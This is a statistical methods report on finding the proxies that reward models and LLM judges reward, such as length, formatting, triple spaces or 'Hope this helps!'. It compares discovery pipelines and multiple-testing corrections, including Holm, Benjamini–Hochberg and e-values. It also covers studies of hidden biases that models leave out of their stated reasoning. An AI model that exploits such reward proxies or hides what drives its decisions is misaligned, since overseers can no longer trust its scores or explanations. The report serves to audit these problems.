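| Lai and colleagues | 14–48 accepted biases per judge | The judge's errors and explanations, then results on the test data |
| He and colleagues | 15 tendencies or 6 suspected biases for one reward model | Which response in each pair scored higher |

In any sample of scored responses, some harmless features will correlate with high scores by chance. A generator given the scores will tend to propose those features, and a test on the same scores will then tend to confirm them. A generator without access to the outcomes cannot pick up these chance correlations, which is the main attraction of the methods of Arcuschin and colleagues and of Movva and colleagues. Movva and colleagues can even test features on the same pairs of responses used to generate them, because the votes had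 no influence on the features.

A list taken from earlier papers may be tested on the same data it came from, because there are few public preference datasets and many studies share them. If a paper reported that raters in a certain dataset favour jargon, testing jargon on that dataset again would not be an independent check.

Wang and colleagues show the generator scores and deal with the problem afterwards by validating the surviving candidates on prompts that the search did not use. Lai and colleagues also use separate datasets for discovery and testing, but the separation weakens after the first round because biases are added to the list based on their test results, and the list shapes the next round of proposals. They also tried a version that postpones all testing to the end, which would avoid this. This version found 27 biases instead of 29 for one judge and 21 instead of 27 for another.

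The dependence is closest in *RewardExplainer*, which uses the same pair of responses to generate an explanation and then to test it. The test still provides some evidence, because the edited responses get new scores. But if part of the higher-scoring response's lead came from a quirk of its wording, almost any edit could lower its score and seem to support the explanation.

Hiding the outcomes from the generator makes its proposals less likely to be real. Suppose a blind generator lists 100 candidates, of which 5 are real, and a generator given the scores lists 100, of which 20 are real. At 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, 54% of the discoveries from the blind list would be false, compared with 20% from the other list. The 20% figure holds only if the investigator tests that list on new data.

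### Which proxies each method favours

People tend to list problems that are familiar and easy to name, as all seven of the running examples in this report are. LLMs that rely on general knowledge share this tendency, and the wording of the prompt can strengthen it. The prompt used by He and colleagues gives as examples of shortcuts "unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, structure, prestige language, confidence, or validation". Three of the six biases they suspected are "verbosity padding", "polished prestige style" and "assertive decisiveness". The reward model may well have all three, but the explainer had also trained partly on data built to display known biases, so finding them again is less of a discovery than it looks. Wang and colleagues named no examples in their prompt, and their search found features such as ending with "Hope this helps!" and claiming to learn continuously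 from conversations.

That search has a different limitation. It is unlikely to find length, one of the best-known proxies, because it discourages attributes that require large changes to a response, and the rewriter has instructions to keep the length about the same. These restrictions do make the tests cleaner. The first proposals can only describe features that occur in the sampled responses, although later variations can go beyond them.

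In the applications that Arcuschin and colleagues use, the proposing LLM sees attributes of people, and most of the effects they found concern gender and ethnicity. An LLM that has to guess what might matter is unlikely to propose triple spaces.

The features that Movva and colleagues' method can find depend on how the responses in each pair differ. For two of their datasets, people were given the same instructions to start conversations about values. In one, 21 different models wrote the responses, and the features mostly concerned style, tone and refusals. In the other, a single model wrote four responses meant to express different values, and the features mostly concerned content, such as whether a response discussed social justice. If both responses in every pair were equally confident, confidence could not appear on the list. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct,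 so they left out questions with objectively right answers. Their method would therefore not suggest test-passing as a candidate.

*BiasScope* relies heavily on the judge's explanation of its mistakes. This is risky because Arcuschin and colleagues found effects that models rarely mention when explaining their decisions. A teacher model that compares the two answers may detect what the explanation leaves out, but this is not guaranteed.

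Lai and colleagues checked whether the starting list determines what the method finds. They replaced it with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, and ran one round on three judges. The method again found mostly biases about length, complexity and confirmation, and almost no social ones. The researchers suggest that social bias largely doesn't affect the judges when they evaluate answers. Alternatively, social biases may have had little chance to appear, because the test questions cover general knowledge, logic, maths and code.

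Open-ended proposals seem to describe individual scores better than a fixed list does. When He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain pairs in its own words, 35–38% of its explanations passed both edits, depending on the reward model. When it had to choose from an earlier method's fixed list of attributes, 19–23% passed. Both figures probably count explanations that did not fit the pair as failures, which would explain why 19–23% is below the 25% expected from random edits. The explainer they trained reached 38–48%, but its training used this kind of test.

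### Several wordings of one proxy

The main results table for hiring decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* has 13 rows. Six are about gender, six are about race or ethnicity, and one is about speaking Spanish. Some of the gender rows have names that differ only in a capital letter, such as "Favors Male – gender" and "Favors male – gender", but the edits behind them differ. Some change pronouns, some change first names, and some add explicit markers such as "male Director".

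For GPT-4.1, six of the 13 rows show a significant hidden effect, three for gender and three for race. The gender effects are −3.0 and −2.8 percentage points for two attributes defined as favouring men, and +2.9 for one defined as favouring women, so all three reflect the same small advantage for women. Counting significant rows would overstate the number of biases, because the six rows reflect only two, one for gender and one for race.

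Arcuschin and colleagues kept these versions separate because different edits may capture different aspects of a bias. An effect that appears with both names and pronouns is also less likely to come from a peculiarity of one edit, though each version adds a test.

Suppose a list contains 10 harmless features in four wordings each. At a threshold of 0.05, the 40 tests produce two false positives on average. Merging the wordings first leaves 10 tests and an average of 0.5 false positives. Merging also makes real effects easier to detect if the investigator corrects for multiple testing. One common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the 200-pair length experiment would need p < 0.00125 and would detect a true effect of 0.15 points 13% of the time. With 10 tests, the threshold would be 0.005 and the detection rate would rise to 25%.

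Merging similar attributes reduces the number of tests only if it happens before testing. Wang and colleagues group similar attributes by meaning before each round of testing, then remove any remaining duplicates by hand at the end. The manual step makes the final list easier to read, but those duplicates have already been tested.

They also adjust for duplicates when comparing searches. Each attribute's effect on the reward counts in full only if no stronger attribute resembles it:

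total = sum of effect × (1 − highest similarity to any stronger attribute).

If a search found two attributes with effects of 2.0 and 1.5 points and a similarity of 0.9, the second would add only 0.15, for a total of 2.15 instead of 3.5. Finding the same bias again under a different description therefore adds little to the total.

Movva and colleagues designed their network to avoid one kind of duplicate. Features in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative, so the network tends to learn "response A has more emojis" and "response B has more emojis" as separate features. Allowing negative values combines them into one, just as a single two-sided test covers both "favours men" and "favours women".

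Automatic merging misses many duplicates. The *BiasScope* list for one judge has 14 entries even after the teacher model compared every pair. It includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", and both "action bias" and "actionable information bias". Merging those two pairs would leave 12 entries, and treating elaboration, explanation and information as one bias would leave 10. Similarity scores can also miss duplicates. He and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the explanations given for the same pair were near-duplicates by their measure. Yet in one of their examples, a response gets credit both for using direct wording "instead of conversational filler" and for removing "unnecessary conversational padding".

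Merging too many candidates can hide a real proxy. Two of Lai and colleagues' judges have an "action bias", but one prefers detailed, actionable information even when it is dangerous, and the other prefers a direct solution over one that leaves the user something to do. Merging by name would combine these two different candidates. Merging by meaning can also fail. Spelling mistakes, repeated words and triple spaces would all fit under "typographical errors", but Skywork-V2-8B penalised the first two and rewarded the third. A single test of typographical errors could have averaged these effects into a small penalty and missed the preference for triple spaces.

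## Which correction suits a list fixed in advance?

An investigator who fixes the list of candidate proxies before seeing any results knows how many tests there will be, so they can use a standard correction to limit false discoveries. The best correction depends mainly on what the investigator will do with a positive result.

### Two error rates

Suppose an investigator declares R proxies real, but V of them have no effect. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is P(V ≥ 1), the chance of at least one such mistake.

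The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of mistakes among the declared proxies:

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

Taking the larger of R and 1 makes the share zero when there are no discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) and noted that the two rates are equal if no candidate has an effect, and that otherwise the FDR is smaller. If an investigator declares nine real proxies and one false one, the result counts as a failure under the FWER, but the share of false discoveries is only 10%.

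Controlling the FWER makes sense when the investigator plans to claim that a model pursues one named proxy, because a developer might retrain the model because of that claim alone. The detector in *TextSeal* (2026), a method for watermarking AI-written text, similarly corrects for the number of stretches of a document it searches for the watermark. This correction limits the probability of falsely accusing a human author, however long the document is.

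Controlling the FDR suits screening, where a positive result only leads to a follow-up experiment on that proxy. Wasting one follow-up in twenty does little harm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study of automated edits to prompts, uses an FDR correction because it is less conservative and therefore better suited to exploration. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) gives similar advice, but recommends controlling the FWER when investigators expect most candidates to have no effect.

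An FDR guarantee covers the whole list of discoveries and can fail for part of it. Suppose a scan with an FDR of 5% yields 20 proxies, of which 15 are well known and five are new. On average one of the 20 is false, and it is probably among the new ones. An investigator who reports only the five new proxies could therefore publish a list that is 20% false. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2012) warns against selecting from the discoveries in this way, which is why a claim about one named proxy needs FWER control.

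Some corrections guarantee their error rate only if none of the candidates is real. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a guide to planning experiments with several outcomes, calls this weak control. Weak control is of little use here, because length or some other familiar candidate often has an effect. The four corrections below provide strong control, which guarantees the error rate no matter which candidates are real, although one of them needs an assumption about how the tests are correlated.

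### Bonferroni and Holm

Suppose an investigator tests the seven running examples on one reward model and gets the invented p-values below. Without a correction, five are significant at 0.05. The last four columns give the threshold for each p-value under each correction.

| Proxy | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0028 |
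| Formatting | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 | 0.0055 |
| Confident tone | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 | 0.0083 |
| Citation count | 0.020 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 | 0.0110 |
| Approval | 0.041 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 | 0.0138 |
| Rater-pleasing style | 0.060 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 | 0.0165 |
| Test-passing | 0.400 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0193 |
| **Discoveries** | 5 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

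The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, K. With seven tests, the threshold is 0.05/7 ≈ 0.0071, and only length meets it. The probability of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of the tests' separate false-positive probabilities, which is at most K × 0.05/K = 0.05, whether or not the tests are correlated.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer proxies:

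1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), the next with 0.05/(K − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and declare only the proxies before it.

Length and formatting pass. Confident tone fails, because 0.012 is above 0.0100, so the investigator stops with two discoveries.

The looser thresholds are still safe. Suppose K₀ of the K proxies are harmless. At most K − K₀ real proxies can come before the first harmless one in the sorted list, so the threshold it faces is at most 0.05/K₀. The probability that any of the K₀ harmless proxies meets a threshold of 0.05/K₀ is at most 0.05, again whatever the correlations.

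Holm's method would have changed one published result. Arcuschin and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to agree or disagree with political statements while posing as a Democrat, a Republican or a radical version of either, and to keep this identity out of its reasoning. They made seven comparisons, so their Bonferroni threshold was also 0.0071. Posing as a radical Democrat raised the model's rate of agreement by 12.9 percentage points, which they reported as not significant (p = 0.008). This was the fourth-smallest p-value, and the three smaller ones were below their Holm thresholds. Holm's threshold for the fourth would have been 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the result would have been significant.

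One practical advantage of Bonferroni is that the investigator knows every threshold before collecting any data, which makes it easier to plan sample sizes and stop some tests early.

Both methods allow for the worst possible pattern of correlation, so they are stricter than necessary when tests are positively correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated six pairwise comparisons among four models with no true differences. At least one false positive occurred in 19.2% of the 2,000 simulations without a correction and in 4.2% with Bonferroni, slightly under the permitted 5%.

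The Romano–Wolf procedure recovers some of the lost power by estimating the correlations from the data. The investigator resamples the prompts many times, keeping all the score differences from each prompt together, and records the largest result that arises by chance each time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the procedure for small evaluations that reuse the same items, provided there are at least 30 items. The gain is modest at moderate correlations. At 0.5, the threshold for the smallest of the seven p-values would rise from 0.0071 to about 0.009.

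### Benjamini–Hochberg

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a threshold of k × 0.05/K.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value meets its threshold.
4. Declare that proxy and all those with smaller p-values.

In the example, citation count is the last proxy to pass, because its p-value of 0.020 is below its threshold of 0.0286. The investigator declares it significant, along with length, formatting and confident tone.

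The procedure uses the highest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries at or below 5%. If none of the seven proxies had an effect, a cutoff of 0.020 would produce 7 × 0.020 = 0.14 false positives on average. Four proxies meet that cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.14/4 = 3.5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 to include approval would increase the estimate to 0.287/5 = 5.7%, which is above the limit.

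Benjamini–Hochberg can declare a proxy a discovery even if that proxy misses its own threshold. Suppose the p-value for length had been 0.0075 instead of 0.001. Holm's method would stop at the first test and give no discoveries. Benjamini–Hochberg would still give four, because citation count would still pass its threshold and the method also accepts the three proxies with smaller p-values.

This also means that the result for one proxy depends on the rest of the list. Suppose the investigator adds five well-known proxies that all have tiny p-values. Approval becomes the tenth smallest of twelve, its threshold rises to 10 × 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0417, and its unchanged p-value of 0.041 passes. Adding 13 useless candidates instead, for a total of 20, would leave length as the only discovery. An investigator who could choose the additions after seeing the results could decide whether approval counts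 as a discovery.

The investigator should fix the correction in advance, along with the list, because the same seven p-values give one, two or four discoveries under different respectable corrections. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) points out that researchers who find little with an FWER correction are free to switch to the FDR. Anyone who would have switched can claim only the FDR's weaker guarantee, even if they didn't need to switch.

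### When correlation matters

The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independent tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a higher p-value for a harmless proxy must never make the other p-values tend to be lower.

One-sided tests on averages over many response pairs, which are close to normally distributed, meet this condition as long as no harmless proxy's result is negatively correlated with any other result. Results from rewrites of the same originals tend to be positively correlated, so they usually meet it. Results for confidence and hedging might not, because a chance pattern in the data that makes one seem to raise the score could make the other seem to lower it.

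For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controlled the FDR for two-sided tests of normally distributed results, whatever the correlations. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro, in which the FDR is above 1.04% when it should be at most 1%. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that with a target of 5%, the worst possible FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests. For one-sided tests it is at least 8.1%, in an example where harmless and real candidates are negatively correlated.

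These examples need very long lists and carefully arranged correlations. The survey *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (2010) mentions several simulation studies in which the procedure controlled the FDR well under realistic correlations. For screening proxies, an FDR of 6% instead of 5% would make little practical difference.

Investigators who want a guarantee without any assumption can use the *Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure*. It follows the same steps, but first divides 0.05 by

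1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For seven tests this sum is 2.59, so the procedure runs at a level of 0.0193 and only length passes. The same sum limits the FDR of ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg, which with seven tests and a target of 5% cannot exceed 0.05 × 2.59 ≈ 13% under any correlation. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives short proofs for both procedures.

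The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction loses substantial power, as *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes. For 100 tests, it divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19, which makes them stricter than Bonferroni's for the five smallest p-values. It can therefore find more proxies than Bonferroni only if it finds at least six. An investigator who expects fewer would usually do better with Holm's method, which also works under any correlation and controls the FWER too. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) derives an FDR bound for negatively dependent tests that avoids the sum, but warns that the bound may not be very practical.

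### A longer list or more data?

A stricter threshold requires more data to detect the same effect. Suppose a proxy has a standardised effect (Cohen's d) of 0.2, slightly larger than in the length example. The number of response pairs needed is

n = ((z_a + z_power) / d)².

Here z_a is the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant, and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power. The table uses a Bonferroni correction and one-sided tests, which require the investigator to name the direction of each effect in advance.

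| Proxies tested | Threshold | z_a | Pairs per proxy | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 155 | 155 |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 2.45 | 271 | 1,897 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.29 | 427 | 42,700 |

Two-sided tests would need about 197, 312 and 468 pairs per proxy.

Because the normal distribution has thin tails, making the threshold 100 times stricter only doubles z_a and raises the number of pairs per proxy by a factor of less than three. The total number of pairs is 275 times larger mainly because there are 100 proxies to test. All the proxies can share the same prompts, but each needs its own rewrites and scores.

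An FDR correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg requires fewer pairs than Bonferroni if the list contains several real proxies. If 10 of the 100 were real, all with effects of 0.2, Benjamini–Hochberg would need about 300 pairs per proxy for 80% power, compared with 427 for Bonferroni. If only one were real, the two would need almost the same number.

With a fixed budget, each candidate added to the list leaves less data for the others. Suppose an investigator ranks 100 candidates by plausibility, and eight of them are real proxies, each with an effect of 0.2. Four of the eight are in the top 20, two are in the next 30, and two are in the last 50. With one-sided tests and a Bonferroni correction, the investigator could expect to find the following numbers of real proxies.

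| Candidates tested | Real proxies on the list | Found with 10,000 pairs | Found with 50,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Top 50 | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

With 10,000 pairs, testing all 100 candidates would probably reveal fewer real proxies than testing only the top 20, because each candidate would get just 100 pairs. With 50,000 pairs, the top 20 would have more data than they need, and it is better to use the extra pairs to test more candidates. A sensible plan is to choose the smallest effect worth detecting, work out how many pairs per candidate that requires, and test as many of the most plausible candidates as the total number of pairs allows.

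### Dozens of attributes on a limited budget

Investigators can also save money by dropping unpromising candidates early. Arcuschin and colleagues did this when they tested attributes that an LLM had proposed for hiring, loan and admissions decisions. The model made a decision on each of two versions of every application, one with more of the attribute and one with less or none.

Because the decisions were yes or no, they used *McNemar's test*, which considers only the applications where the two decisions differ. If the attribute has no effect, these should split about evenly between approvals with the attribute and approvals without it. With b of one kind and c of the other,

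z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the decisions differ for 100 of 1,000 applications, of which 65 are approved only with the attribute and 35 only without it. Then z = 30/10 = 3.0 and p is about 0.003. The effect is 3 percentage points, close to the average the researchers reported. It would be significant if this were the only test, but not on a list of 50 attributes, where the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.001.

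Arcuschin and colleagues divided 0.05 by the number of attributes that entered testing, including those they later dropped, which typically gave a threshold between 0.0003 and 0.0016 for each attribute. For GPT-4.1's hiring decisions, they started with 76 attributes and reported six as biases. Dividing only by the number of attributes left at the final stage would have ignored the chances that the dropped attributes had to produce a false positive.

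Testing started with 200 applications per attribute and continued in four to six stages. Depending on the attribute, the final tests used between 766 and 2,500 applications. To allow for the repeated checks, the researchers used an *O'Brien–Fleming* rule, a method from clinical trials that sets very strict thresholds early on. After a fraction t of the data, the threshold is

2 × (1 − Φ(z* / √t)),

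where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z* is the number of standard errors needed at the end. If the final threshold is 0.001, then z* is 3.29. The threshold halfway through is about 0.000003, so only a very clear effect ends a test early.

They also dropped attributes that were unlikely to reach significance. Once the two decisions had differed for at least 25 applications, they simulated the rest of the test and stopped if the chance of reaching significance was below 1%. This cannot create false positives, because it only removes candidates, but it can occasionally discard a real effect. Together, the stopping rules saved about a third of the calls to the models and cut the total cost from roughly $7,500 to $5,000.

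The study covered seven models and three tasks, with a separate correction for each of the 21 combinations. Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false positives to 0.05 per combination, or about one in total. The study reported 52 biases, so chance should account for only about 2% of them, which is very strict for a screening study. Edits that changed something besides the intended attribute could account for more.

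A stricter threshold mainly makes small effects harder to detect. If decisions differ for 20% of 1,600 applications, the smallest effect that the test would detect with 80% power rises from 3.1 percentage points at a threshold of 0.05 to 4.6 points at 0.001. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine but smaller biases may not reach significance, especially when data are limited. They favoured precision because looser thresholds would require more computation and might let in more false positives. They defend another cautious step, filtering out influences that the model mentions in its reasoning, on the grounds that the credibility of the reported biases "matters more than catching every instance".

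They also say the reported effect sizes should be read as lower bounds, because the strict rules suppress borderline findings. Those rules do make the number of biases a lower bound, but the winner's curse tends to inflate the effect sizes, and stopping early when a result looks strong inflates them further.

About a third of the 52 biases have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, even though they passed a much stricter test. This is probably because the interval method treats the two versions of each application as unrelated, which loses the precision gained by pairing them.

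A long list can also make a missed effect look like evidence of no effect. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested 281 attributes on loan decisions by Gemma-2-9B, with a significance threshold of 0.00018. The model approved applications from women 2.2 percentage points more often (p = 0.003). This missed the threshold, and the researchers concluded that demographic biases found in earlier work did not appear in this task. In their main loan experiment, which had a shorter list, they counted a 2.1-point preference for women in a newer Gemma model as a bias.

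## What if the list is written or extended after looking at the data?

Every correction for a fixed list depends on K, the number of tests. If researchers chose the candidates based on the scores, counting only the listed candidates makes K too small, because it leaves out the features they would have listed had the scores been different.

Suppose an LLM reads 200 pairs of responses with their scores. The responses differ in 1,000 independent features, none of which affects the score. The LLM proposes the ten features that correlate most strongly with the scores, and an investigator tests those ten on the same 200 pairs, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. About five of the 1,000 features will have p-values below 0.005 by chance, and all five will be on the list because the LLM picked the strongest associations. The investigator should therefore expect about five false discoveries.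 The chance of at least one is over 99%, although the correction was meant to limit it to 5%.

Dividing by 1,000 instead of 10 would restore the guarantee. But an LLM that reads responses leaves no record of the features it considered but left out, so in practice the correct divisor is unknown.

Testing the list on fresh data avoids the problem. The five lucky features had small p-values because of chance patterns in the first 200 pairs, which don't make small p-values any more likely on 200 new ones. Because the investigator fixed the list before seeing the new pairs, only the candidates tested on those pairs need counting, even if the search went through thousands of others. Here there are ten, so a threshold of 0.005 again limits the chance of a false discovery to 5%.

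Each set of held-out data can serve as a fresh test only once. If an investigator sees a candidate narrowly miss, rewords it and tests it again on the same pairs, those pairs have become part of the search. The data also have to be new in the respect that the claim covers. A claim about prompts in general needs new prompts, because new rewrites of the old responses would share many of the old responses' quirks.

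Splitting a dataset reduces statistical power. Suppose there are 400 pairs and one of 1,000 features has a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing every feature on all 400 pairs, with a Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests, would detect the effect 48% of the time. Using 200 pairs to choose ten features and the other 200 to test them would detect it only about 30% of the time. It is therefore better to use all the data and correct for the number of candidates if an investigator can count them, but splitting is safer if they can't. With language models, investigators can often generate new prompts instead of dividing the old ones.

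### A discovery set and a replication set

*UNMASK*, the automated search for shortcuts in text data, takes two precautions. The LLM that proposes features reads example texts without their labels, and the pipeline tests the features on one part of the data, then retests those that pass on another part.

Its main demonstration uses a dataset of sentence pairs, and a classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each candidate is a line of code, such as a check for the word "never" in the second sentence, so running it shows exactly which examples have the feature. The LLM proposed 625 features, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. Testing each feature against each of the three labels makes 516 tests on the discovery set, and the pipeline applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to them. A feature must also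 occur often enough and have a large enough association, and it must then be significant again on the second part of the data.

Because the proposing LLM never saw the labels, the discovery stage would be valid without the replication. The second test makes the screening much stricter, since a harmless feature that passed the first test by luck has only about a one-in-twenty chance of passing again. It also gives a new estimate of each association, free of the winner's curse from the first stage. The pipeline loses some of that benefit when it ranks the surviving features, partly by the strength of their association, and keeps the top ten.

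A replicated association shows that a feature goes with a label in the data, but not that a model trained on the data uses the feature. To test that, the investigators have an LLM edit examples to remove the feature while preserving the correct answer. They use code to confirm that the feature is gone and a second LLM to check the meaning, then measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changes. Of the ten features, nine passed this test for one classifier, BERT, and six for another, RoBERTa. In a separate experiment on film reviews, edits showed no effect for any of the 13 replicated features that were common enough to test.

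The feature with the strongest association in the sentence-pair data failed for both classifiers. It pairs a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. Contradictions had ten times the odds of containing this pairing, but only 1% of them do. Removing it lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 percentage points on average, slightly more than for two features that passed for BERT. There may therefore have been too few examples to detect a real effect.

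*UNMASK* also looked for features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of several responses. It searched each of the benchmark's six subsets separately.

| Subset | Main result |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting go with rejected responses |
| Safety | Apologetic refusals go with one label (odds ratio 161) |
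| Ties | Length matters (odds ratio 2.0), although the subset is meant to be neutral |
| Math | An instructive opening goes with preferred responses |
| Factuality | Headings distinguish the two groups |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates is significant |

Without a correction, 95 harmless candidates would produce almost five significant results on average. Finding none shows that the procedure can return an empty list, which an LLM asked to name some shortcuts would rarely do. The subset may still have a shortcut that a line of code cannot express, or one too weak to detect.

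This experiment had no reward model, so the pipeline skipped the edits. The results describe the benchmark's labels, and some of the features may belong to the intended objective. In the Safety subset, for example, a refusal may be the right answer to a harmful request. A reward model that scored well on the benchmark could have learned any of these features, but only a test on the model itself would show whether it did.

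### Seventeen finalists on unseen prompts

Because Wang and colleagues showed the reward scores to the LLM that proposed candidates, their error control depended entirely on fresh data, which they used twice.

The first check was the validation test on held-out prompts. GPT-5 mini had made all the edits during the search, but validation added two rewriters from other companies and pooled the results. An attribute passed if the reward model favoured it and the LLM judge disfavoured it, both with p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes entering validation in that topic. Manually removing duplicates and attributes that people would not mind left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

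They committed to these 17 and tested them on prompts that no earlier stage had used, this time requiring p < 0.01. For each candidate, they compared twice the median of the three rewriters' p-values with this threshold, so a candidate could pass only if it was supported by the results from at least two rewriters.

| Reward model favours it | Judge disfavours it | Candidates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
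| Yes | Yes | 10 | Claiming to learn continuously from conversations |
| Yes | Not significant | 3 | Ending with "Hope this helps!" |
| Not significant | Yes | 2 | Long paragraphs in lists of TikTok ideas |
| Not significant | Not significant | 2 | A "Notes" section inside code documentation |

The seven of 17 candidates (41%) that failed were not all false discoveries. "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, with a corrected p-value far below one in a billion. It failed because the judge chose the version with the phrase exactly half the time. An investigator who wants to know what the reward model rewards would count it and the other two candidates in that row as real proxies.

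The four candidates that failed for the reward model had corrected p-values of 0.02, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.57. The uncorrected values were about 0.001, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.03, so each would have been significant at 0.05 as a single test. All four also raised the average score with all three rewriters. Most of them probably have some effect that was too small, or too dependent on the rewriter, to meet the stricter standard.

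The size of the effect depends heavily on the rewriter. Writing long paragraphs in TikTok lists raised the score by 6.37 points when GPT-5 mini made the edits, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 points with the other two rewriters. In all four failures, the effect was largest with GPT-5 mini, which the search had used. Testing on new prompts removes the luck of a particular set of prompts, but a search can also overfit to one rewriter's habits, and detecting that requires testing with a different rewriter.

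The paper describes its final Bonferroni correction in two ways. The appendix text says the correction was applied separately for each topic, which would multiply each p-value by two or three. The caption of the results table says every p-value was multiplied by 17, and the table's numbers match the caption. With the smaller factors, 15 candidates would pass for the reward model instead of 13, but the main result would not change, because the number that pass for both the reward model and the judge would still be ten.

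Either factor is much smaller than 6,400, the number of attributes in the search. Correcting for all of them would have required a p-value below 0.0000016, whereas correcting for 17 requires one below 0.0006.

### Evidence that survives repeated looking

A held-out test at the end suits a search that has a clear end, but some searches have none. An LLM agent may test a candidate, get an unclear result, collect more data, and think of a new candidate in the meantime. The investigator doesn't know in advance how many candidates there will be or how often the agent will test each one. Simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed that repeated testing as data come in produces more false positives when ordinary p-values are used.

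An *e-value* is a measure of evidence designed for this situation. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

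Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a study from Google DeepMind, convert p-values into e-values with a standard formula:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the investigator chooses in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of E is exactly 1. A smaller κ makes a bolder bet, with a larger payoff for very small p-values and a bigger loss when p is unremarkable.

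| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 317 |

E-values have the advantage that they can be multiplied. If an agent tests a candidate on two batches of new data in turn, the product of the two e-values is also an e-value, even if the first result influenced the decision to collect the second batch. With κ = 0.5, three batches that each give p = 0.05 produce a combined e-value of 2.24³ ≈ 11. A fourth batch with p = 0.5 would reduce it to about 8. The agent can stop at any point without invalidating the result, but the product must include every batch tested, even those that lower it.

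To control the FDR over many candidates, investigators can use the *eBH procedure*, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg. They fix a target α and the largest number of candidates K that they might test, sort the e-values from largest to smallest, and find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (k × α).

The procedure declares the top k candidates, using the largest k for which all k e-values meet a threshold. With a target of 0.1 and at most 20 candidates, the threshold is 200/k, so one discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, two need at least 100 each, and four need at least 50 each. If the five largest e-values are 120, 90, 70, 55 and 8, the procedure declares the top four because the fourth is above 50, even though none reaches 200.

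The guarantee holds whatever the correlations between candidates, and the proof is short. If the procedure declares R candidates, each has an e-value of at least K/(Rα). A harmless candidate among them adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries, which is therefore no more than αE/K. Adding this up over all the harmless candidates gives

share of false discoveries ≤ (α/K) × (sum of the harmless candidates' e-values).

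There are at most K harmless candidates, and each has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. This bound holds even if the e-values are correlated, which is useful because an agent that has just tested confidence may well propose a related candidate next, such as hedging.

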